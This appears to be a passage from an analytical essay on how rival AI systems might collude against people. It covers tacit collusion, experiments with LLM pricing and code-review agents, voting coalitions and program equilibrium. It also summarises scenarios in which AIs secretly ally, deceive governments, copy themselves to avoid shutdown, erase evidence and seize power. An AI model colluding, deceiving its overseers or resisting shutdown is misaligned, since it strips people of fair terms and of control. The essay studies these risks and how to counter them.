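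Cursor's position may be fairly common. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, 37% of the chief information officers said they used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, though some of those models may come from the same supplier. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Both are venture capital firms that invest in AI companies. Low switching could mean that customers are stuck or that they are satisfied, and a supplier may behave well because customers could leave.

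### Keeping a way out

Making data portable lowers the cost of leaving. If that cost falls from 30 to 10 in the two-period example, people get 50 and then 30. The total is still 80, but portability helps people who can't save the early payment. For them, 50 followed by 30 is as good as 38.7 in both periods, compared with 26.5 before. Portability also helps if the AIs pay nothing extra in advance, because people then get 30 in the second period instead of 10.

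Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Brian Viard, which found that the largest phone company lowered its prices substantially once American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when changing companies. Mobile phone companies strongly resisted a similar rule, which suggests that they profited from customers who couldn't easily leave. Their resistance doesn't prove that customers had paid more overall, since a company that has already paid to attract customers will always want to keep them. Portability has limits with AI, because people can move their files to a new system more easily than their habits.

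A long contract could remove the problem by fixing the payment at 40 in both periods, if a court could enforce it. Klein and colleagues doubt that a contract can cover everything that might go wrong, and enforcement can be slow. The energy company Westinghouse cancelled contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s, and nearly three years later courts still hadn't decided the cases.

A contract that covers only part of the deal can be worse than none. Suppose it guarantees people 40 but doesn't specify the quality of the AI's service. The AI might then save 10 by providing a service worth 30 less to them. People lose as much as they would if the AI cut the payment by 30, but the AI gains only 10 instead of 30, so it would have offered them less in advance. Farrell and Shapiro called this the principle of negative protection. Contracts with AI systems would be especially prone to it, because people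 can check a payment more easily than the quality of advice.

Klein and colleagues expect that when two assets depend heavily on each other, one party will tend to own both. A company can follow the newspapers' example by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it. The model may be less capable than the best ones, and the company still has to buy chips and electricity. Owning the computers also doesn't determine what the AI does if it has goals of its own. Klein and colleagues similarly note that employees can cheat an owner if they are the only ones who know how to maintain the equipment.

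People could also keep a second AI ready. Suppose this costs 4 in the first period and lowers the cost of leaving from 30 to 10. If the AIs would have paid people fully in advance, the 4 is wasted, and people get 76 instead of 80. If the AIs would have paid nothing in advance, people get 66 instead of 50. A second AI therefore works like insurance, and it's worth buying when people doubt that the opening offer covers what they will lose. It must be a different model, because reaching the same model through another cloud company can help if a developer cuts off one customer, but probably not if the developer withdraws the model everywhere.

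People who keep their skills have more to fall back on if they don't make a deal with an AI. Doctors could examine some patients without AI, and schools could use systems that give hints instead of answers. This takes effort every year, and it may seem pointless while several AIs are competing, because people's best alternative to one AI is another. The skills become valuable if the other AIs leave the market or if none of them will offer better terms.

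## When rival AIs collude without an agreement

A second AI helps people only if it will offer them better terms than the first. It might not, even if the two systems have never exchanged a message. Each may have learned that the other matches any better offer the next day. Raising an offer then means giving people more without winning anyone over, so both AIs may stop doing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. Rivals with no agreement each keep their terms bad for the other side of the market because they expect retaliation if they offer better.

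### How patient the AIs have to be

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out the standard model for firms that sell to customers. The same model applies to AIs that bid for people's cooperation.

Suppose n equal AIs want a town's cooperation, which is worth 40 units per period to them. The townspeople have 10 without a deal. If the AIs compete, they raise their offers to 40, and the townspeople get the full value. If every AI offers only 10, the townspeople divide evenly among them, and the AIs share the other 30.

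An AI that goes along with this gets 30/n per period. With a discount factor of δ, that is worth (30/n)/(1 − δ) in total, counting the current period. If it offers slightly more than 10 instead, the whole town comes to it and it gains almost 30 once. The other AIs then start competing again, and nobody gains anything in later periods. So each AI sticks to the low offer if

(30/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

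Two AIs need a discount factor of at least 0.50, three need 0.67, five need 0.80 and ten need 0.90. The 30 cancels out, so these thresholds would be the same if the AIs left people 25 instead of 10.

The threat to compete again is believable because once the others pay 40, no AI can gain by paying anything else. Rivals can also retaliate more harshly. One claim in a European case involving the shipping group Compagnie Maritime Belge was that shipping companies had chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival. AIs could similarly outbid a defector for the workers it depends on most.

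The same trade-off determines whether an AI keeps a promise to people, so patience both helps and hurts them. At a discount factor of 0.9, ten AIs could limit people to 10.

Colluding is usually easier than keeping a large promise, because an AI that outbids its rivals gains only until they respond. If AIs value next year at 0.8 of this year and change their offers once a year, at most five of them can collude. If they change their offers every day, they value each day at about 0.9994 of the day before, and up to roughly 1,600 of them can collude. Even the AI with a one in six chance of retirement each month, which would break its promise to people for a gain of 100, could collude with more than 160 others if they all changed their offers daily.

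So almost any AI with a long horizon passes the test, however many rivals it has. But passing only means that collusion can last once it exists. Competition is also stable, and so is every offer between 10 and 40. Ivaldi and colleagues say that economic theory can't predict which outcome an industry will settle on. AIs that never discuss their offers would have to arrive at the same low figure by watching each other. An obvious number, such as a legal minimum wage, could make that easier.

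### What makes collusion easier or harder

Other market features also change how patient the rivals must be. The table applies Ivaldi and colleagues' formulas to two AIs, changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the simple case | Discount factor that two AIs need |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| Offers stay fixed for 10 periods | 0.93 |
| 50% chance each period that a newcomer bids 40 | 0.67 |
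| AIs can't see each other's offers, and 20% of the time no workers are available | 0.63 |
| One AI can pay up to 40 and the other up to 30 | 0.75 |
| Human cooperation becomes 10% more valuable each period | 0.45 |
| Human cooperation becomes 30% less valuable each period | 0.71 |
| Its value is randomly 50% above or below average | 0.60 |
| 20% chance each period that a breakthrough drives one AI out | 0.63 |

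AI systems can change their offers faster than any human employer, so they easily meet the condition that colluding rivals interact frequently. People could make this interaction less frequent by selling their cooperation in large, infrequent contracts, much as the US government bought vaccines in bulk. With more at stake in each vaccine auction and a longer wait until the next one, a supplier had more to gain by undercutting the others and less to fear from retaliation. But this conflicts with the advice to make many small deals with an AI so that it never gains much by breaking one. A long contract also gives people more time to become dependent on the AI that wins it.

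Visible terms help people compare offers, but they also let the AIs see when a rival has stopped colluding. If offers are secret, an AI that hires nobody can't tell whether a rival outbid it or no workers were available. The AIs can still collude by competing for a while after every failure to hire. In the row with hidden offers, two AIs with a discount factor of 0.9 would need to pay 40 for two periods after each failure, so people would get competitive terms in about two periods out of seven.

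People can get some of both advantages by collecting offers privately and choosing which rivals to show them to. AIs that set different terms for each worker would also find it harder to monitor each other.

Whether new AI systems can enter the bidding depends on what people are offering. Few companies can afford to train one of the most capable systems, which protects the existing ones from new rivals. For ordinary work, a cheaper system might be good enough to bid. But a newcomer helps people only if it competes, and one that has learned from similar data might quickly adopt the same low offer.

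Innovation in AI should also make collusion harder, because an AI that expects a better model to replace it soon has less to lose from a price war. But this effect almost disappears if the AIs change their offers every day. A 90% chance of being driven out within a year is only about a 0.6% chance per day, which raises the discount factor that two AIs need to sustain collusion from 0.50 to 0.503.

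The value of human cooperation would probably fall over time as AI systems learned to do without people. A steady fall makes collusion harder for the same reason that it makes an AI's promises less reliable. If everyone knew when the AIs would stop needing people, both would unravel backward from that date. People would gain little from the collapse of collusion, since the AIs would soon be unwilling to pay much anyway. But an AI has the most to gain by abandoning the collusion during a rush to build data centers, so workers might do best by asking for more then.

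An AI that can pay workers more than its rival can has less reason to collude. If A can pay up to 40 and B only up to 30, A can win a bidding war by paying 30 and still gain 10 per period. A therefore loses less from a war than B does, and accepts an even division of workers only if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If A hires 60% of the workers, the threshold falls to 0.60. If B can pay only 20, A would gain 20 per period by outbidding it but only 15 by colluding on equal terms, so A would refuse an even division however patient it was. AIs with similar training may need people to a similar degree, which would make collusion easier.

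AIs would also probably meet each other in many markets, since general-purpose systems could hire workers, give advice and deal with governments in thousands of towns at once. Ivaldi and colleagues report that firms collude more easily when they face each other in several markets. In the example with limits of 40 and 30, suppose B is the stronger bidder in a second town. Each AI could take the town where it can pay more and leave the other alone. An AI that bid for its rival's town would start a bidding war in both, and the discount factor they need to sustain collusion falls back to 0.50. Contact in many markets is probably the condition for collusion that AI systems would meet more fully than human firms do.

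### Wage-fixing and bidding rings

Most research on collusion is about sellers who keep prices high. It applies directly when people buy something from AI systems, such as medical advice. When people sell their work or their consent, the AIs are the buyers, and collusion means they pay too little. Human buyers have colluded in this way too. Employers have fixed wages, and members of bidding rings have arranged for only one of them to bid seriously in an auction. Southern laws against enticing workers away from their employers also held down pay.

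A bidding ring holds together more easily in an open auction than in a sealed one. Suppose two AIs, A and B, can each pay up to 40, and B is supposed to drop out so that A can win at 10. In an open auction with rising bids, A sees at once if B keeps bidding and can then bid up to 40, so B gains nothing by cheating, even if the two never meet again. In a sealed auction, A must bid without seeing B's bid. If A bids just over 10, B can bid slightly more and gain almost 30. Only the prospect of losing future profits would stop B, so the condition on δ applies again.

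The ascending auction, which beats negotiation with one fewer bidder, is therefore risky when the bidders might collude. Sealed bids would be safer, particularly if people didn't publish the losing bids afterwards. People could also refuse any offer below a set minimum. If the bidders still collude, people are in effect bargaining with a single AI.

### Experiments with AI sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action earns the most in each situation. But they needed long training, which firms seemed unlikely to tolerate.

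Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested them in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. According to Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, seeing each other's past prices but not the formula that determined sales. Both were told to maximize long-run profit. One version of the instructions warned against undermining profitability, and another pointed out that a lower price can bring in more sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, but prices were above the competitive level with both, and higher with the first.

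Fish and her co-authors also tested why this happened. They returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed worry about a price war, and prices rose. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, as rivals do when they reward high prices and punish low ones.

The strength of the effect depends on the model. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the agents colluded less. With the instructions that had produced the highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the price a monopolist would choose. With the other instructions, average prices were below the competitive level.

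Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion survives when the agents differ. Their agents ran on a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and sold a product that cost $1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by writing a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 into their instructions. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

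| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | never |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one agent can see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
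| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |

Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, which makes competition among three to five sellers look more effective than it was, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. According to their own demand formula, it is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five, so prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% too high. The three sellers' average of $2.00 is also exactly what a monopolist that owned all three would charge. Collusion was therefore strongest with three agents, and became weaker and slower to form as more joined. Some of it remained with five, even though their prices never settled. In the simple model,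 agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could collude in groups of up to 20, so the groups of five were patient enough and were probably limited by the difficulty of coordinating.

Whether it is better to face several AIs depends partly on how they differ. Unequal patience and unequal information each cut the price increase by more than half, but a difference in model size hardly helped customers. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one learned to follow, so an older model and its more capable successor might collude well. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a high price, probably because the program didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices stable. Two AIs built in very different ways may therefore be better rivals than two that differ only in capability.

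The results were less encouraging with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents raised prices by 57%, and the increase was still 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal information. These tests had five runs per condition. The two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, that would earn each of them only about 7% more than competing would, so the behavior wasn't simply better collusion. Short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents priced too low, at about $1.05, which barely covered their costs.

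Telling the agents not to collude worked for GPT-5-mini, whose prices fell to the competitive level or below, but it can backfire with a weaker model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tests of a small DeepSeek model in a similar market. With ordinary instructions to maximize profit, its average price was $1.67. When the researchers told it to avoid collusion, the price rose to $1.90 and profits fell, so both customers and sellers were worse off. GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions better.

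AIs can also collude through quantities, as an employer does when it hires fewer people to keep wages down. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, let language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in cheaper production. The price depended on the total output. Against programs that played the standard competitive strategy, the models did well. Against each other, they produced less than competing firms would, and the price rose to as much as twice the competitive level. (The paper's abstract puts it at 200% above that level, which would be three times.)

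In markets with firms of different sizes, the larger firms held back output, while small ones sometimes produced more than the competitive amount. When Deshpande and Jacobson made a few of the largest firms respond to the market by maximizing their own immediate profit, prices returned to the competitive level. The equivalent in a labor market would be to make the largest AI employers keep hiring as long as another worker was worth the wage.

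Evidence about AI buyers is closer to the situation of people who sell their cooperation. Garra reports that Fish and her co-authors extended their study to first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Earlier research had found that Q-learning programs collude in these auctions too. This supports applying the pricing results to buyers, but an auction for an item differs from a negotiation with workers, who can compare working conditions, change employers or go on strike.

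### Breaking up collusion that has already started

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens when someone tries to end collusion between AI agents. Two agents review each other's code rather than compete in a market. The rules allow them to accept code only after reading a complete log of the partner's work, but they can send only short messages, and the log never fits. Accepting anyway usually earns more reward. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted code without reading the full log. After two such rounds, he saved the conversation so that he could restart the same pair from that point with one thing changed.

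He used three models and 15 saved conversations for each. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work in the following rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A 10-point penalty for each violation, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
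| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only pairs of agents that had received a reward colluded, but they kept colluding after the reward stopped because they remembered what they had done. Deleting only part of their memory was often not enough to stop them, and which part mattered depended on the model. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the past chat, but DeepSeek continued.

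When Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the newcomer always followed the rules, but its partner kept accepting unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of cases for the three models. In a market, this leftover habit would do less harm, because an AI that kept offering people 10 while the newcomer offered more would lose them.

But in a market nobody can switch off the reward, because paying people less stays profitable, so the row where the reward continues is more relevant. Within five rounds, the pair was colluding again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Pairs of entirely new agents were colluding by then in only 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 with Gemini. When the replacement was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs. So people who replace one of two colluding AIs may find that the new one soon learns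 to collude from the old one.

Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion when the reward had stopped, but while the reward was still running, new pairs of agents could start colluding. Memory also lets people hold an AI to a deal. They would probably want it to keep its record of deals with them and delete its record of other AIs' offers, but Cahyono's results with partial memory suggest that such a selective reset could fail.

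Removing the cause worked best. Once Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, they almost always rejected the faulty work he gave them to check. This also shows a limit of the experiment. The agents had faced a rule they couldn't satisfy, and Cahyono acknowledges that accepting a summary was a fairly reasonable way around it, whereas rivals who underpay people aren't working around a broken rule. He also ran two market experiments, but new agents in them didn't start out competing, so he couldn't tell lasting collusion from habit.

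Garra tested three remedies in a pricing game where the incentive to collude is always present. A warning in the instructions lowered prices somewhat. Reducing the agents' profits by the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active "random entrant" as an extra competitor lowered prices the most, to below the competitive benchmark for that market. These results are preliminary and come from one model, but they fit the theory that rivals stop colluding when collusion is less profitable or when an outsider takes their customers.

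Fines are harder to use against AI systems that pursue their own goals, because a system without property can't pay them. They could still work if the AI cared about money that a trustee held for it, or if the fine fell on a company that could change how the AI behaved. Adding a competitor can work even if the colluding AIs don't care about fines, but only if the competitor doesn't join them. The number of such competitors people need may differ from the number that makes collusion fail in a laboratory.

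### From pricing games to bargaining with people

In these experiments, the researchers told the agents to seek profit and set their patience with a number in their instructions. An AI with goals of its own might care about the distant future much more than a firm does, which would make collusion easier. Two such AIs might also differ in patience more than the paired agents did. The experiments don't show which is more likely. They show that a capable model can arrive at high prices without anyone asking it to collude, so an AI wouldn't need to be hostile to people to end up exploiting them.

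Telling the agents not to collude worked with GPT-5-mini because the model followed its instructions. It may not work with an AI that is bargaining with people because its goals differ from theirs. People can't count on such an AI to follow the instruction when doing so would work against its goals.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* addresses the objection that collusion may only appear in small artificial markets, because changing demand, different costs and new competitors could break it up in real ones. The paper replies that real markets also have stable groups of rivals and predictable seasons, which make collusion easier. It argues that AIs that can collude in a bare environment should be able to do so in a richer one. That seems too quick, since the same agents could be good at matching one visible price and poor at everything else. But algorithms can raise prices in real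 markets too. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. Those algorithms set prices for profit-seeking firms, so the study is better evidence about commercial AI systems than about AIs with goals of their own.

The pricing games represent customers with a formula, so customers can't refuse to buy as a group, keep one seller's offer secret from another, or reward a seller for abandoning the collusive price. People who bargain with AIs can do all of these. They could offer a ten-period contract to the first AI that pays a fair price, so its rivals couldn't win the business back by retaliating the next day. In the simple model, this raises the discount factor that two AIs need to sustain collusion from 0.50 to 0.93. Workers would need some organization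 to do this, because an AI gains little by abandoning the collusive price for a single worker.

A real bargain also covers more than price. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would count as cheating in an industry where firms tacitly keep prices high. If the products differ, firms may not know which improvements their rivals will punish. Two AIs bargaining over pay, safety, privacy and a human veto would face the same problem. One might promise better safety without meaning to start a bidding war, and the other might retaliate. A tacit understanding is therefore more likely to cover a simple figure, such as an hourly wage, than every part of a deal. People might do better to ask competing AIs for different kinds of improvement than only for more money.

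AIs could get around this difficulty by talking to each other. Most of the pricing experiments allowed no messages, so they provide little evidence about what AIs would agree to if they could communicate. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve language models secret ways to coordinate with a partner in competitive games. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time, even though they were told the advantage was unfair.

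## Why rival AIs might side with each other instead of with humans

AIs that cooperate to hold down pay still want people to work for them. Two AIs could go further by taking control of resources together and dividing them between themselves, excluding people. Suppose two AIs and a united human side share a country whose resources are worth 100 units. Each AI has 49 votes, the human side has 2, and any group with at least 51 votes can divide the resources as it likes.

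### What two votes are worth

In a vote among people and two AIs, people's 2 votes give them as much power as either AI, because any two of the three parties have a majority and no party has one alone. The index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954 measures a party's power as the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition, one party at a time, in which that party's arrival creates a majority. Three parties can join in six orders. The second to join always creates the majority, and each party comes second in two of the six, so each has a third of the power.

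No division of the 100 units is stable. If AIs A and B take 50 each, people can offer A 60 and keep 40, which leaves both better off. B now has nothing, so it can offer people an even split. A division could last only if every pair had at least 100 between them, since any pair with less could do better by splitting the 100 themselves. The three pairs would then have at least 300 in total. That counts each party twice, so the shares would have to add up to at least 150, but there are only 100 units.

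This instability protects people, because one of the AIs always has a reason to make them an offer. The protection ends if the AIs can make a binding agreement with each other. They then vote as a bloc of 98 and never need people's votes for a majority, so the human share falls to nothing and each AI gets 50 instead of an average of 33.

But A would gain just as much by binding itself to people and shutting out B. Suppose the AIs form the lasting alliance with probability p, and otherwise people ally with one of the AIs and split the 100 evenly with it. People then get 50 × (1 − p) on average, which is about 33 if all three alliances are equally likely and 10 if p is 0.8. People's average share therefore depends on whether AIs would find it easier to commit to each other than to people.

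Trust matters in the same way if people and B bid for A's support. Suppose A thinks that people would keep a promise 60% of the time and that B would do so 90% of the time. Even if people promise all 100 units, their offer is worth only 60 to A. B can beat it by promising 67 units, which are worth 60.3 to A, and keep 33 for itself. If A trusted people more than it trusted B, people could outbid B.

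People also have to act together. If two human groups have one vote each, an AI with 49 votes needs both groups to reach the 51 required to win, so its rival only has to pay one of them to stay out. People's votes become worthless if one AI grows strong enough to win alone.

### The argument for an alliance of AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin* in 2022 that the obvious outcome of a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity is that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with people. The argument needs five premises:

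1. The AIs are strong enough together to win without people.
2. Each AI expects to do better if the AIs exclude people than if they share with them.
3. The AIs can communicate, or can predict each other well enough not to need to.
4. The AIs can make agreements with each other that last.
5. People can't take part in those agreements.

Yudkowsky's reason for the last premise is that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

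The more of the world people keep, the more reason AIs have to unite to exclude them. If twenty AIs and humanity split 100 units equally, each gets about 4.8, and taking humanity's portion would raise each AI's share to 5. If people have 50 units and the AIs split the other 50 equally, excluding people doubles each AI's share, from 2.5 to 5.

An AI might also leave people alone to protect itself. Each AI will probably become outdated as developers build better ones, and if the strongest AIs can seize the property of everyone who is no longer useful, an older AI could lose its property too. It therefore has some reason to support laws that protect the weak. This argument is weaker because AIs could write laws that protect only other AIs. Rival European states did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without giving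 any African ruler a seat.

In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a reason to expect lasting agreements between AIs. Two AIs could build a new agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals and hand their resources to it, so neither would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

If rival AIs could merge into a single agent, that would remove a common obstacle to peace. Suppose A would beat B in a war 80% of the time, and a war would badly damage both. They could avoid the damage by drawing lots with the same odds. But if A lost the draw, it would still be the stronger side and could attack anyway. B's chance of losing everything would then be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%, so B has no reason to accept. If both instead hand their resources to a merged agent that puts 80% of its weight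 on A's goals, A has nothing left to attack with.

People can't merge with an AI in this way, at least not yet. But merging is also hard for AIs, because each has to check that the new agent has the agreed goals. If one AI does most of the design work, the other needs a way to find anything the first has hidden in the new agent.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two AIs might keep a pact without merging if each could see how the other works. Suppose each can either keep the pact or betray it to people. Each gets 2 if both keep it and 0 if both betray it. If only one betrays it, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each AI gets 1 more by betraying the pact, whatever the other does, so both betray it. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the AIs play it only once, the fear of losing future business can't keep them to the pact.

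Tennenholtz (2004) pointed out in *Program Equilibrium* that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Suppose each AI has to act through a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both AIs could submit the same program, which keeps the pact if the other program is an exact copy and betrays it otherwise. Each AI then gets 2. An AI that submits anything else faces betrayal and gets 0 at best, so neither has a reason to change.

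A pact is fragile if each AI cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one of two identical programs. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the two programs no longer match, so the pact fails. Rival AIs from different developers would never match exactly.

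Critch, Dennis and Russell studied programs that look for proofs about each other instead of comparing code in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). One kind searches every proof up to a maximum length and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it.

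When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's. Both cooperate if their limit on proof length is large enough, which follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If there were a short enough proof of this, each program would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove that much, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and with a large enough limit both programs find this proof.

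A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect (betray the other side) sounds friendlier but does worse. When two such programs meet, Löb's theorem now leads both to defect, because a proof that both defect would make both defect. The table shows what the two kinds of program do if their limits on proof length are large enough.

| Opponent | Program that defects unless it proves cooperation | Program that cooperates unless it proves defection |
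|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| A copy of itself | Cooperates | Defects |
| The other program in this table | Defects | Cooperates |

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the last row, previously an open problem, for a specific proof system and checked the result by computer. The friendlier program cooperates and its opponent takes advantage of it. Reading each other's code therefore doesn't guarantee an alliance, since two AIs that understand each other completely could still betray each other because of how their designers set the default.

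The outcome also depends on the limit on proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, the friendlier program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because a proof that the opponent will defect doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Real AIs would usually know only part of how a rival works. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this with eight small programs that received partial information about their opponent. They measured transparency from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. They also varied how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. Then they simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

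Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs had to be at least 80% sure, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. When they had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14 by one measure of transparency and 0.07 by another. Programs that had to be certain cooperated only at full transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about a few pairings that the researchers couldn't settle. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but the change was less clean.

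Duclaux and colleagues also proved that transparency cannot sustain a pact between the programs if each can change what it does without changing what the other observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game. Testing a rival from outside has this weakness, because a program can behave well on the test questions and differently elsewhere.

Large AI systems are far more complex than eight short programs. Their behavior comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove much about it. Duclaux and colleagues expect that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, could help show what one AI can learn about another. Researchers hope to use interpretability tools to catch AIs with hidden goals. If AIs gain access to those tools, rivals could also use them to help verify each other's loyalty.

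People can take some part in such agreements. Critch and colleagues apply their theory to human institutions as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws. An AI could likewise read a human foundation's rules and work out how the foundation should behave. But people can ignore their own rules, and they can't read the AI the way it reads those rules.

### Alliances in two scenarios

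*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes two rival AIs, the American Agent-5 and the weaker Chinese DeepCent-2, that have somewhat different goals but agree in 2028 to support each other against people. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments give the AIs control of new factories.

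In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a successor, Consensus-1, that the two AIs design together. People believe it will serve both countries, but it pursues a mix of the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. Consensus-1 is the kind of merged agent that Wei Dai described. The two AIs avoid a war, and neither has to rely on the other's promise afterwards.

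AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents a scenario with a closer race between three American companies. An AI called Agent-4 fears that its developer will shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, could report what it finds but chooses to cooperate. To keep each other honest, the two AIs combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organization that spans all of the Chinese company's work.

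Other AIs in this scenario take different sides. The American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, an AI from another company, to test each other. Elara-3 becomes more and more confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it points to suspicious behavior by Elara-3, so human experts can't be certain. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. Agent-4, which has copied itself elsewhere, then offers help to the leaders of several dozen countries that fear American dominance. It ends up working with another AI and groups of people, and against a third AI.

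Both scenarios come from the same organization, and neither is evidence that AIs would make these choices. They are useful for showing what an alliance would require. In both, the AIs can talk without people listening, and people have given them enough control to carry out their agreements.

### Why the alliance might fail

Eric Drexler disputes that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. In a 2022 post, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, he argues that collusion depends on conditions people can change. Developers can give AIs different training, information and roles, and limit what they can remember and say to each other. An AI that doesn't know which system it is dealing with, and won't meet it again, has little basis for colluding with it.

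In the other ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4's developer locks the shared memory that copies of the AI use to communicate. Researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier work. The isolated copies all give the simplest excuse, that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict each other when asked about details. If separated copies of one AI can't keep their stories consistent, rivals with different goals would probably find it harder.

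Drexler's conditions may be hard to maintain outside a laboratory. AIs that trade, negotiate and write software for different companies have to communicate, and companies benefit from letting them remember what they learn.

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned a different premise, the scenario's assumption that the leading AI becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defenses stay much the same. He argued that people with good AI tools could secure their computers and detect new diseases early. In the voting example, better defenses would raise the human side from 2 votes towards 51, and at 51 no alliance could win without people. But this works only if the AIs that people use for defense don't join the alliance.

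Even if the AIs could win together, each might do better with some group of people. If several misaligned AIs were planning a takeover, any one of them could expose the rest. People could openly offer it a reward for doing so, backed by courts, contracts and banks, while the AIs would have to plan in secret. An AI in a conspiracy has to trust partners that are already lying and breaking the law, and conspirators often turn on each other after they win. A single company or government could make the offer, so people wouldn't all need to agree. If the AI wanted something modest, the payment could be small.

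Supporters of the alliance argument reply that the AIs wouldn't need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover. They also argue that a small group of people can give an AI money, but can't easily give it legal rights that later governments won't take away, or enough power to defend itself. An AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get would demand far more than people are likely to offer. People may also be too slow or divided to make a good offer, even when it's in their interest.

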